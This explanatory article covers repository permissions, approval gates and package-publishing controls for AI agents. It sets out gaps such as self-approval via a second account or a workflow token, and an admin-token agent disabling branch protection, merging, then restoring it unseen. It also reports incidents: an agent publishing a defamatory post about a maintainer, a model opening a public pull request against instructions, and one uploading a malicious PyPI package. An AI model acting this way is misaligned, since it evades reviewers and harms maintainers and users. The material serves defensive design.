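# Permissions and approval gates for AI agents that can write to code repositories

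## How a change reaches a repository and then the public

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps by calling tools. For software tasks, these tools usually include version control, which keeps every past state of a project's files, and sometimes the services that release finished software to users. Permissions and approval gates limit what an agent can do with these tools. Permissions determine which actions the agent's login can perform, while an approval gate blocks an action until a specified party approves it. Software teams originally set up both controls for human programmers, and agents now work within them.

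### One small fix, from working copy to users

Suppose a charity's website has a sign-up form that rejects any email address with a plus sign in it. The fix is one line of code. The site's files are in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Someone describes the fault in an issue (an entry in the project's list of problems and requests) and assigns the issue to an agent. According to the repository host GitHub, its Copilot cloud agent, for example, can pick up a task from an issue, research the repository, plan an implementation and change code on a branch.

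The agent begins in a working copy, where its edits affect nobody else. It corrects the line and records the result as a commit, a snapshot of the files with an author, a date and a short message. Commits sit on branches, separate lines of development within one repository. Most teams keep a default branch, usually named "main", for the version they regard as current. The agent puts its commit on a new branch and pushes (uploads) that branch to the hosted repository, which leaves the main branch unchanged.

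The next step is a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. Its page shows the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, and lets people discuss it. The most recent commit in the pull request is called the head commit. The agent can push another commit a minute after a reviewer reads the diff, so it matters which commit the reviewer read.

While the pull request is open, a reviewer usually reads the diff, then comments, approves or requests changes. Automated checks usually run too. These are programs that build the site, submit a test address with a plus sign, and report a pass or a failure. On GitHub these checks often run as "workflows", scripts that the team keeps in the repository alongside the code.

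If somebody merges the pull request, main contains the fix, but the charity's visitors may not have it yet. People get a new version of an installed program through a release, which is a numbered version they can download. Changes to a website go live through deployment, which copies the new files to the servers that host the site. A person can release or deploy by hand, or a workflow can do it automatically.

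By default, Copilot cloud agent requires human action at several points on this path. GitHub lets the agent push to only one branch, and the agent cannot approve or merge a pull request or mark its own draft as ready for review. Workflows wait until a user with write access clicks a button to run them. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that approval from the person who asked for the work does not count towards the required number, so someone else has to review it. These settings are specific to Copilot cloud agent, and a project can switch off the wait for workflows. An agent that operates through a person's own login has no such limits unless the login or the repository imposes them.

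### Accounts, tokens and roles

A platform identifies who is acting by a credential, such as a password, token or key. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a personal access token, a string of characters that stands in for somebody's password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, such a token allows whatever its owner can do, except what its settings exclude. A "classic" token gives access to every repository that its owner can reach. The owner can limit a "fine-grained" token to a chosen repository and set separate permissions for things like file contents, pull requests and workflows. An agent given a classic token to fix one form can therefore also reach every other repository open to the token's owner.

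An agent can also have its own identity. On GitHub this is usually a GitHub App, which is software registered with GitHub that an organisation installs on selected repositories. The app's permissions limit what it can do on its own behalf. When it acts on behalf of a user, the user's permissions must also allow the action. There are also deploy keys, which belong to a repository rather than a person. Anyone who holds the private half can use the key, even after leaving the organisation.

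An account's role determines what it can do in a repository. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least to most access: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. Triage is read access plus the ability to manage issues and discussions, and maintain is write access plus the ability to manage some project settings. The important distinctions for an agent's change are between read, write and admin.

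| Action | Read | Write | Admin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change from a separate copy of the repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push a branch to the repository itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give an approval that counts towards a requirement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Merge a pull request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create a release or publish a package | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the protection rules for branches | No | No | Yes |
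| Merge into a protected branch with no approving review | No | No | Yes |

The name "write" is slightly misleading. An agent needs to push one branch to propose a fix from inside the repository, but GitHub's standard role that permits the push also permits approving and merging. Write access also covers both direct pushes and merges in *Repository Permissions*, the role table for Forgejo, an open-source hosting platform. To let an agent propose changes without letting it accept them, a team has to add a control on top of the role.

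### The gates on a branch

Without gates, an agent with write access could merge its fix as soon as it opened the pull request, or skip the pull request and push straight to main. A protected branch is one where the platform enforces rules before it accepts a change. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new branch protection rule by default blocks only force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history, and deletion of the branch. An administrator has to turn on any other protections, such as required approvals and checks. A rule can cover one named branch, all branches, or branches whose names match a pattern, but only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time.

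Rulesets are GitHub's newer alternative to branch protection rules. A ruleset is a named list of rules for branches or for tags, which are labels for particular commits, often releases. Several rulesets can cover the same branch, and where they conflict, the strictest version applies. GitHub's *About rulesets* gives the example of a branch where a ruleset requires three reviews and an older protection rule requires two, so changes need three. Anyone with read access can view the active rulesets, so an auditor can inspect them without an administrator's login. Neither system protects a branch that no rule matches.

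**Required approvals.** An administrator can require a pull request for every change to the target branch, and can separately require a number of approving reviews. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that with only the pull request rule on, somebody must open a pull request but nobody has to approve it. With required approvals on, the platform blocks the merge until enough accounts with write access have approved. Because the platform counts accounts rather than people, an agent that controls a second account may be able to supply the approval itself.

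**Dismissal of stale approvals.** Say a reviewer approves the one-line fix, and the agent then pushes another commit that also changes where the form sends its data. If the approval still stands, the change can be merged without any reviewer having read the new commit. To prevent this, GitHub offers a setting that records the diff at the moment of approval. If the diff later changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. Reviewers may therefore have to repeat their work, sometimes because of changes that have little to do with the author, since merging related work into the target branch can also alter the diff. A milder setting keeps old approvals but requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. GitHub recommends full dismissal for teams that worry about people slipping unapproved content into approved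 pull requests.

**Code owners.** A CODEOWNERS file can assign parts of a repository to people or teams. For example, the charity's security lead could own everything that handles personal data. GitHub requests a review from the owners when a pull request changes their files, but their approval is optional unless an administrator requires it on the target branch. One owner's approval is then enough, even if a file has several owners. GitHub reads the list from the target branch, so a pull request cannot change its own reviewers by editing the file. Once merged, however, the edit could change the reviewers of every later pull request, so GitHub's *About code owners* advises teams to assign an owner to the CODEOWNERS file too. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the line names an account without sufficient access, so a typing error can accidentally remove an approval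 gate.

Rulesets can also require approvals from specific teams. An administrator can list up to 15 teams, give each one a set of file patterns, and require up to ten approvals from each. If the required number is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request for information but does not wait for its approval.

**Required checks** block a merge into the target branch until particular automated checks have reported a result of "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". A check can therefore pass without a test having run. The result may also not come from the testing system, because any person or integration with write access can set the status of any check unless the administrator specifies which app it must come from. In GitHub's "strict" mode, the proposed branch must also include the latest state of the target branch. The "loose" mode drops that condition, which reduces the number of test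 runs but lets through changes that pass on their own and fail when combined with other changes.

**Merge queues.** On busy branches, a merge queue catches pull requests that pass their checks separately but fail together. For example, one pull request might rename the function that validates email addresses while the agent's fix still calls it by its old name. Each passes its checks, but the form breaks when both are merged. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the queue builds a temporary branch from the latest main plus the first pull request in line, then another that adds the next pull request, and runs the required checks on both. If the agent's pull request is second, the combined branch fails, so the queue removes the agent's pull request and merges the other. Administrators turn the queue on for a particular target branch. Pull requests enter it after meeting the branch's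 other requirements, and it tests only whether they work together, without adding a reviewer.

By default, branch protection rules do not apply to administrators. An agent that runs on an administrator's token can therefore bypass every requirement in those rules, unless someone has enabled the option that forbids bypassing. Rulesets instead use an explicit bypass list, which can include apps as well as people.

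### When a merge publishes

In the story of the sign-up form, merge and deployment were separate events, but many teams have joined them through continuous deployment. GitHub's *Continuous deployment* defines this practice as using automation to publish and deploy software updates, typically after automatic building and testing. GitHub's *The fundamentals of continuous deployment in DevOps* (2022) describes the goal as faster releases, with as little need for human intervention during deployment as possible.

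A sample workflow from GitHub starts on any push to main and runs a job that deploys to "production", the usual name for the live system that users see. Merging a pull request into main counts as a push, so the workflow starts when somebody merges the agent's pull request. Some minutes later, visitors to the charity's site are using the new form, without anyone having made a further decision. If the merge had also included the altered data destination, that change would have gone live the same way.

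GitHub Pages turns the files in a repository into a website. An administrator or maintainer picks a source branch, and GitHub publishes the relevant files whenever someone pushes changes to it. The site is public even if the repository is private. Any branch can be the source, so a team could protect main with every available rule but mistakenly publish from a branch that has none.

If deployment is automatic, anyone who can merge a change can publish it. The team can revert the commit later, but anyone who used the form in the meantime will already have sent their data.

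A team can add an approval gate before deployment. GitHub lets an administrator attach required reviewers to a deployment environment such as production, and the deployment job then waits for approval. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the list can include up to six users or teams, only one of which has to approve, and an optional setting stops whoever started the deployment from approving it. Reviewers need only read access, so this approval, unlike required approvals on a branch, can come from someone who cannot change the code. The gate is optional, and on GitHub's cheaper plans it is available only for public repositories. Package registries, which distribute software components to other programmers, have their own release controls.

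The platforms let the people who run repositories turn each gate described here on or off. Those people disagree about who or what must approve an agent's change before it takes effect. Some want a person to approve every change, some would let agents approve changes that could do little harm, and some would worry less about approvals than about what the agent's credentials allow it to do.

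## What write access lets an agent do, including approving its own work

The gates on a branch may block actions that an agent's role allows, so the agent's effective authority is the set of actions its credential permits, minus those the platform blocks. Suppose the agent that fixes the charity's sign-up form has write access, and nobody has protected main. The agent can merge its own fix. If an administrator then requires one approving review on main, the agent can no longer merge without an approval, even though its credential hasn't changed. If the administrator later exempts the agent from that rule, it can merge alone again.

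### Which permission each action needs

Software operates GitHub through an application programming interface (API), and GitHub checks for a particular permission with each type of request. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it offered more than 50 permissions, and the token's owner can set each one to no access, read, or read and write. GitHub Apps have similar permissions. Most of the gates in the right-hand column exist only if an administrator has turned them on.

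| Action | Permission the agent needs | Gate that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | "Contents" (write) | A pull request requirement or push restriction on that branch |
| Open a pull request | "Pull requests" (write) | None in the branch rules |
| Submit a review, including an approval | "Pull requests" (write) | GitHub refuses an approval from the pull request's author |
| Merge a pull request | "Contents" (write) | Required approvals, required checks, push restrictions |
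| Arm automatic merging | Write access to the repository | The repository must allow the feature, and the merge still waits for every requirement |
| Edit build workflows | "Workflows" (write), as well as "Contents" | A pull request requirement, with a code owner's approval if the team requires one |
| Change protection rules | "Administration" (write) | None in the branch rules |

A push restriction allows only listed people, teams and apps to push to a protected branch. Merging a pull request counts as a push to the target branch, so an agent that is not on the list can push its own branch but cannot merge it into the protected one. Accounts on the list still have to open a pull request where the branch requires one, and GitHub still blocks their merges when required checks fail. The list does not restrict administrators.

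Automatic merging lets an agent request a merge before reviewers have approved it. According to GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*, anyone with write permission can enable it on a pull request once the repository allows the feature. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that the merge then happens when all required reviews and checks have passed. If the agent enables it on the email fix, a reviewer's approval may trigger the merge, even if the reviewer meant to merge later. On a site with continuous deployment, the approval may also publish the change. GitHub disables automatic merging if someone without write permission pushes to the pull request, but an agent with write access can add commits without disabling it.

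Changing workflow files requires a separate permission. Aviator's *GitHub App permissions*, from a vendor of merge automation, says that its product needs this permission even to merge a pull request that contains workflow changes. The extra control makes sense because a workflow can have more access than the agent that edits it. Each run gets its own token, which may have write access to the repository, depending on the settings. GitHub also warns that when a team runs its own build machines, anyone who can fork the repository and open a pull request, which usually requires only read access, may be able to steal that token. A team assessing what an agent can do therefore has to count the credentials the agent could reach as well as the one the team issued.

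An agent with write access under GitHub's "Administration" permission can remove the branch protection rules that enforce approval gates. The vendor Trunk requests only read access, according to its *GitHub App permissions*, so that its product can read the rules but not edit them.

Write access also lets an agent dismiss a blocking review when the reviewer who requested changes is unavailable, unless an administrator has restricted dismissals to particular people or teams.

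Exemptions can let an agent skip the approval gates on a protected branch. GitHub's *Allow bypassing required pull requests* (2021) introduced a list of people and teams who can change a protected branch without a pull request, and suggested using it for an automated process that edits files through the API. An organisation can also create a custom role that can bypass branch protections. GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022) distinguishes this permission from another that lets its holders push to protected branches but still holds them to the rules. The two have similar names, so a team that wants its agent to push to main can easily choose the wrong one.

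### Bundled permissions

To propose the email fix from inside the repository, the agent has to push a branch and open a pull request, so it needs write access to both "Contents" and "Pull requests". "Contents" also covers merging, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*. "Pull requests" also covers reviews, and GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists the same permission for approving a change, requesting changes and commenting. The minimum access an agent needs to propose a change is therefore also enough to approve and merge somebody else's change. None of the 50 permissions separates proposing a change from accepting one.

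An agent can approve a pull request through GitHub's API by sending one request that identifies it and gives the verdict "APPROVE". GitHub requires explanatory text from a reviewer who comments or requests changes, but not from one who approves. If the agent does not specify a commit, GitHub attaches the review to the latest one, even if the agent read an earlier version. When merging, the agent can optionally specify the commit it expects at the head of the pull request, in which case GitHub refuses the merge if the head is different.

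GitHub could split the "Pull requests" permission so that an identity could open pull requests without being able to review them. GitHub already stops an account from approving a pull request it opened, so the split would mainly help teams that run several agents. If the charity has one agent for forms and another for page layout, each needs the permission to propose its own changes, and so each can approve the other's. After a split, the charity could let both agents propose changes without letting either review them. Both could still merge, because "Contents" allows it, so main would still need a required approval.

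### A borrowed login and an agent's own identity

Many agents run on a developer's computer with the developer's own token and can do whatever that token allows. If it is a classic token, the agent may keep that access indefinitely, since GitHub doesn't require classic tokens to expire. If the developer is an administrator, the agent may also be able to change the protection rules.

When an agent approves a change with a developer's token, GitHub records the approval under the developer's account. The record includes the account's name and type, the verdict, the time and the commit. In GitHub's sample record, the account type is "User". The entries would be the same if the developer had submitted the review, so a later reader cannot tell from the record which of them approved the change.

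An agent with its own identity is easier to limit and trace. A GitHub App has no permissions by default, and GitHub advises whoever registers one to select only those it needs. Commits by Copilot cloud agent name Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author. GitHub signs these commits, so a reader can confirm that they came from the agent and that nobody has altered them since. Each commit message also links to a log of the session in which the agent made the change.

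Attribution is harder when nobody starts the task. When Copilot runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who set up the automation. That person cannot approve them, so the approval requirement still holds, but they may not have known about the changes attributed to them.

Sharing a developer's login with an agent blocks one kind of self-approval that a separate agent account allows. If the agent opens a pull request with the developer's token, GitHub treats the developer as the author and blocks approval from that account, whether the developer or the agent submits it. If the agent has its own account, the developer can approve work they asked the agent to do. A separate account therefore gives a clearer record of who did what, but the platform needs another rule to prevent this kind of self-approval.

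### The forms of self-approval

Self-approval means that whoever made a change also approves it, either directly or through another account or agent they direct. In the simplest case, an agent opens a pull request and approves it from the same account. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that GitHub blocks this. However, the block applies only to whoever opened the pull request, and other people may have written some of its commits. Suppose a bot opens a pull request to update a software component, and the agent pushes a commit to it that changes the sign-up form. The block does not stop the agent from approving its own commit, because the bot opened the pull request. To prevent this, the team would need the optional rule that someone other than the last person to push must approve the latest push.

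An agent with tokens for two accounts with write access can get around the author block by opening the pull request from one and approving it from the other, because GitHub counts approvals by account, not by person. A throwaway account is less useful, because only approvals from accounts with sufficient access count towards the requirement. By default, any user can still submit an approving review in a public repository, according to GitHub's *Managing pull request reviews in your repository*. An administrator can limit approvals to accounts with at least explicit read access, which mainly prevents misleading approvals from appearing on the page.

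A build bot can also supply the approval. GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows, can submit reviews with the token that each run receives, so anyone who can edit a workflow may be able to make it approve their own change. In January 2022 GitHub added a setting that controls whether Actions can approve pull requests. GitHub said this was to stop users from meeting the approval requirement through Actions and merging changes that no other user had reviewed. It left the approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, but let organisation administrators turn them off. In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to pull requests that Actions creates. Creating and approving are now allowed or forbidden together, as they are in the "Pull requests" permission, so a team that wants its workflows to propose updates must also let them approve changes. The setting covers only reviews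 that Actions submits as itself, so it doesn't stop a workflow from using a stored token to submit a review from another account.

One agent can write a change and another can approve it. If each has its own account with write access, GitHub has no general rule for checking whether the same person directs both. However, GitHub says that reviews by GitHub Copilot do not count towards required approvals, even though the page displays them in the same group as approvals that do. Somebody who glances at that list could easily think the change has one more valid approval than it does.

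Because an agent has a separate identity, the person who requested a change from it may also be able to approve that change. For Copilot cloud agent, GitHub does not let the requester supply a required approval. GitHub's pages differ on how this works. According to one, a person who assigned Copilot to an issue cannot approve the resulting pull request, while an earlier guide allows the approval but does not count it. The merge has to wait for another reviewer either way.

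The Copilot rule has gaps. It has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. GitHub states it for pull requests that a person asked Copilot to create, so it may not cover a colleague who asks Copilot to add commits to someone else's open pull request and then approves the result. It also applies only to Copilot. If a different agent opens a pull request from its own app account, the developer who instructed it is not the author, so the ordinary block on authors approving their own pull requests does not apply to them. The rule also means that a developer who works alone can never provide the required approval for Copilot's changes, and has to drop the requirement or use an administrator's power to merge without it.

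The last form of self-approval is bypassing branch protection as an administrator. A team can turn on the option that forbids bypassing, but an administrator can turn it off again. An older list of app permissions from GitHub includes a request that removes the enforcement of branch protection on administrators and another that restores it. An agent with write access to "Administration" could remove the enforcement, merge its change with an administrator's credential, and then restore the enforcement. Anyone who checked the branch settings afterwards would find them in order. Teams can avoid this by not giving agents administrative access, but an agent that uses a developer's login may have that access because the developer does.

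### How GitLab handles the same cases

GitLab, another hosting platform, calls pull requests "merge requests" and provides approval settings on its paid tiers. By default, the author of a merge request cannot approve it, but GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* explains that the author can override this block by editing the approval rule for that merge request. A project has to turn on a separate setting to prevent such edits. Without that setting, the default protects against mistakes more than against an agent determined to get its change merged.

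By default, GitLab lets people who add commits to someone else's merge request approve it, but a project can change a setting to forbid this. The setting can fail when someone rebases the branch, which means replaying its commits on top of a newer version of the project. Rebasing can replace the original committer's name with the name of whoever did the rebase, and the original committer may then be able to approve. Agents often get chores like rebasing, so one agent could unintentionally let another approve a merge request that the other had added commits to.

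GitLab can also require approvers to enter a password or sign in again through their organisation's login service. An agent with only an API token would fail this step, though one that also has the password might not. This is closer to a check for a human approver than anything in GitHub's approval rules described above, but GitLab provides it to support electronic signatures. Automated approval is otherwise an ordinary use of the platform, and GitLab advises teams that automate both the creation and the approval of merge requests to wait for it to process the commits before approving, so that it does not accidentally reset the approval.

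According to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*, an administrator in an organisation that runs its own copy of GitLab can prevent the maintainers of every project from letting authors or committers approve their own work. An agent with a maintainer's login then cannot allow self-approval in its own project.

### When another approval adds protection

All of these rules are meant to ensure that someone other than the author approves a change. Having two accounts is not enough to ensure this. Suppose a reviewer approves 10% of harmful changes. If a second reviewer has the same error rate and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of harmful changes.

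If the first reviewer approves a harmful change with probability *p*, and the second then approves it with probability *c*, the chance that both approve it is *p* × *c*. If the reviewers have equal error rates and make mistakes independently, *c* equals *p*. If the second reviewer approves everything the first does, *c* is 1 and the result is *p*, the same as with one reviewer. When *p* is 10% and *c* is 50%, 5% of harmful changes get through, compared with 10% for one reviewer and 1% for two independent ones. A second review therefore helps even when the reviewers' mistakes are partly correlated, as long as the second reviewer sometimes rejects harmful changes that the first approved.

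When one party controls both accounts, *c* is 1 for any change that party wants to merge. Requiring a third or fourth approval would make no difference if the same party could supply those too.

Two agents under the same direction are harder to judge, because they may notice different things. If they run on the same model, they may share a mistaken belief about which email addresses are valid, and the reviewing agent will accept the author's error. If they read the same issue, misleading text in it could steer both. GitHub removes hidden characters from the text that users pass to Copilot, which blocks one way of planting instructions, but an attacker can also write misleading text in plain view. Using different models and giving the reviewer different information would probably lower *c*, though a team would have to measure by how much. Human reviewers can also miss the same errors, because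 someone who sees a trusted colleague's approval may read the diff less carefully.

For the same reason, the requester's approval is a weak check even when the requester is careful. Suppose the requester writes an issue asking the agent to send the form's data to an address that the charity no longer controls. The agent does so. The requester sees that the result matches the request and approves it. A colleague who did not write the issue is more likely to notice that the address is out of date.

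## Publishing packages and web pages without a person's approval

If that colleague notices the out-of-date address soon after the merge, the team can revert the commit before anyone uses the form. Publication is harder to undo because outsiders take copies. When a developer installs a published package, their machine saves its code and may run it immediately. The publisher can withdraw the package, but that doesn't delete the copies or reverse the effects of code that has already run.

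Much of this copying is automatic. Many projects use a bot that proposes an update whenever a component they rely on has a new version, and attackers hope that a malicious version will spread before anyone notices it. According to GitHub, its own update bot, Dependabot, has waited since July 2026 until a version is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates.

In a public repository, an agent can publish its work before a merge, because anyone can read a pull request as soon as the agent opens it.

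### What one credential can publish

Suppose the charity turns its form into a package for other charities to install. Programmers share JavaScript packages mainly through npm, a registry that GitHub owns. An agent can publish there with a granular access token, which GitHub (2022) introduced so that owners could limit a token to chosen packages, network addresses and dates. npm's older tokens stopped working in December 2025. A granular token that can publish lasts at most 90 days, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

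npm normally requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, to publish with a granular token. An automated job can't provide one, so the owner can set the token to bypass this requirement. An agent with such a token can release a new version of any package the token covers without anyone's approval, unless the package's settings block publishing with tokens.

GitHub is phasing out direct package publishing with npm access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication (2FA). GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced on 31 July that these tokens could no longer create further tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish a package. Before that, anyone who found a leaked token could use it to take over the owner's account. GitHub aims to end direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027, after which a maintainer will have to approve any version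 submitted with one.

npm also scans new packages for malware before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) puts the usual delay at about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. A malware scan would probably let through a form that sends data to an old address by mistake.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, has fewer gates. A publisher's software sends a token instead of a password, and the uploaded file becomes public without a further step. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022), a draft standard for a new upload system, lists the lack of a way to stage releases among the current system's faults. It also notes that creating a new project requires uploading at least one file. An agent with its own PyPI account can therefore publish under an unused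 name.

PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token. Previously, an attacker could have added a malicious file to a version that people had used safely for years, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). The change affects few projects, since only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. An agent with a valid token can still publish a new version.

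On GitHub Pages, any account that can push to a site's source branch can publish to the site, unless the team has protected that branch. An agent with its own GitHub account can also create its own repository and site. It administers that repository, so it controls the rules for what it publishes there.

Blogging systems often handle approval through roles. In WordPress, a contributor can write posts but needs someone else to publish them, while an author can publish their own. Contributors also can't upload images by default, so giving an agent an author's login to let it illustrate its drafts also lets it publish those drafts without approval.

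| Credential | What it can publish | Person's approval by default |
|---|---|---|
| npm token that skips the second factor | New versions of the packages it covers | None, until the change planned for January 2027 |
| Other npm token, or a login session | New versions of the packages it covers | Second factor at upload |
| PyPI token | New versions of the projects it covers | None |
| Login that can push to a GitHub Pages source branch | The whole site | None |
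| WordPress author login | Its own posts | None |
| WordPress contributor login | Nothing | Someone with a higher role publishes the draft |

### Trusted publishing

A token stored in a settings file for 90 days is easy to steal, and an agent may find it while working on another task. Trusted publishing, which both npm and PyPI offer, replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials tied to a named workflow.

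On npm, a maintainer first registers the repository and workflow file that may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity, which the workflow sends to npm. If the statement matches the maintainer's entry, npm accepts the upload. A copy of the workflow in another repository would not match. The first successful upload ties the entry to the repository's permanent identity, and an entry expires if no upload succeeds within two days of its creation.

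A match shows which workflow is trying to publish, but doesn't show that a person wanted a release. npm's sample workflow starts whenever someone pushes a tag that begins with "v", then runs the tests and publishes. An agent with write access can push such a tag unless a rule protects it, so it can release the charity's form without holding an npm token. npm suggests restricting who can create release tags and requiring approval through deployment environments.

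Adding trusted publishing to a package also doesn't disable older ways to publish. npm continues to accept tokens until a maintainer selects "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens". A package can have up to ten trusted publishing entries, and according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), an upload needs to match only one of them. If the charity has a strict entry for finished versions and a forgotten, looser one for test versions, an agent that can start the looser entry's workflow can publish through it.

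Many Python projects still don't use trusted publishing. PyPI's safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, told a meeting in May 2026 that adoption had risen from about 10% to about 30%, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Bernát Gábor's Recap of the 2026 Python Packaging Summit*.

### Staged releases

In a staged release, the public cannot install an uploaded package until a maintainer approves it. npm made this generally available on 22 May 2026. A workflow or an agent runs the command "npm stage publish", which places the finished package in a queue. This step never requires a second factor, so it can run unattended. A maintainer can then view the package's details and download the file to inspect it. Once the malware scan is complete, the maintainer approves or rejects the package, using a second factor to confirm the decision. npm does not accept trusted publishing credentials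 for the approval, so the workflow that staged the package cannot also release it.

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining staged publishing with trusted publishing. The charity's workflow can then only stage a new version of the form. If the agent pushes a release tag by mistake, the version waits in the queue and no other charity can install it.

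The protection depends on when and how the maintainers set up the package. Trusted publishing entries created since 3 September 2026 allow only staging unless a maintainer adds direct publishing. Entries from before 20 May 2026 still allow direct publishing, so projects that adopted trusted publishing early may have weaker protection. InfoQ (2026) describes both staged and trusted publishing as opt-in and unevenly adopted. Staging does not turn off ordinary publishing for the same package. To make approval unavoidable, maintainers have to limit every trusted publishing entry to staging and disallow tokens.

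Even then, npm's instructions don't require the approver to be someone other than whoever staged the package, so the developer who asked the agent for a release can approve it. The maintainer also doesn't have to open the file before approving it. npm is gradually introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one second-factor check. This is convenient for a project split into dozens of packages, but it makes the maintainer less likely to inspect each one carefully.

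PyPI has no equivalent yet. *PEP 694* remains a draft, and its staged previews are not expected before 2027, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Its purpose is to let publishers test a release before making it public, and anyone with permission to upload to the project could publish the staged version. An agent with an upload token could therefore both stage and publish a release unless PyPI added a stricter policy, which the draft allows.

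### Reviewers on a deployment environment

The charity can also use GitHub's required reviewers for deployments to hold back a package, by running its publishing job in an environment that has them. It can then name that environment in its trusted publishing entry on npm, so that npm rejects uploads from jobs outside it. A pause on GitHub also works for PyPI releases, and is useful because PyPI has no staging queue.

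Environment reviewers approve a job before it runs. In npm's sample workflow, the same job builds and publishes the package, so the reviewers can read the source code but not the finished package, which doesn't exist yet. A maintainer who approves a staged release can download the exact file that users will receive. Only the maintainer could therefore find code that a compromised build tool added during the build.

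Self-approval is possible here as well. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced an option to prevent it, but the option only blocks the user who started the deployment. If an agent pushes the release tag from its own account, the developer who told it to can still approve the job. The charity would need to leave that developer off the reviewer list, which may be difficult if only one or two people understand the form.

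### A blog post attacking a maintainer

All these controls protect a package or site that somebody else has set up, so none applied when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post on its own site in February 2026. The agent had proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change. The agent responded with the post, which accused him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh, the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts.

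Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the agent had replied to the closed pull request with a link to the post. The Longterm Wiki dates the post 11 February and lists it under github.io, the domain GitHub uses for Pages sites. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a reprint of Shambaugh's follow-up, quotes the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents with little supervision, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to create a website and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before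 publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for the first explanation included posts of about 1,000 words that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them.

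If the operator's account is accurate, the agent had standing permission to publish, and the missing gate was a person reading each post before it went online. matplotlib's own gate did keep the agent's code out. The operator wanted the blog as a way to follow the agent's work without receiving messages. A private site would have done that, and the operator could have read the attack on Shambaugh before anyone else did.

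### A pull request against instructions

An OpenAI model did not follow an explicit instruction about where to publish. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a model designed to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had assigned it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small language model.

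OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model opened pull request 287 on the public repository. OpenAI doesn't say whose GitHub account it used, but anyone with an account can usually propose a change to a public repository from a separate copy, so the model didn't need special permission from the contest's organisers. Requiring approval before a merge could have stopped the organisers from accidentally merging the result, but it could not have kept the result private.

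The restriction on outside access was supposed to keep the model's work inside OpenAI, but it failed. No separate step required a person to approve a public post. The Slack instruction described what OpenAI wanted but could not block an upload.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions, which cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite it. One came from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. The leaked method helped the contest, and OpenAI reports no harm from its release, but a leaked password or customer's data would have been just as impossible to take back.

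OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of its actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A person's approval is therefore required only when the monitor detects a problem. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It has not published the detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how often a similar post would get through.

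### A malicious package on PyPI

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed a more harmful publication. In a security exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The company's setup instructions told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI.

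Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Early in the run, the model recognised in its written reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack. It then wrongly concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, and never revisited that conclusion.

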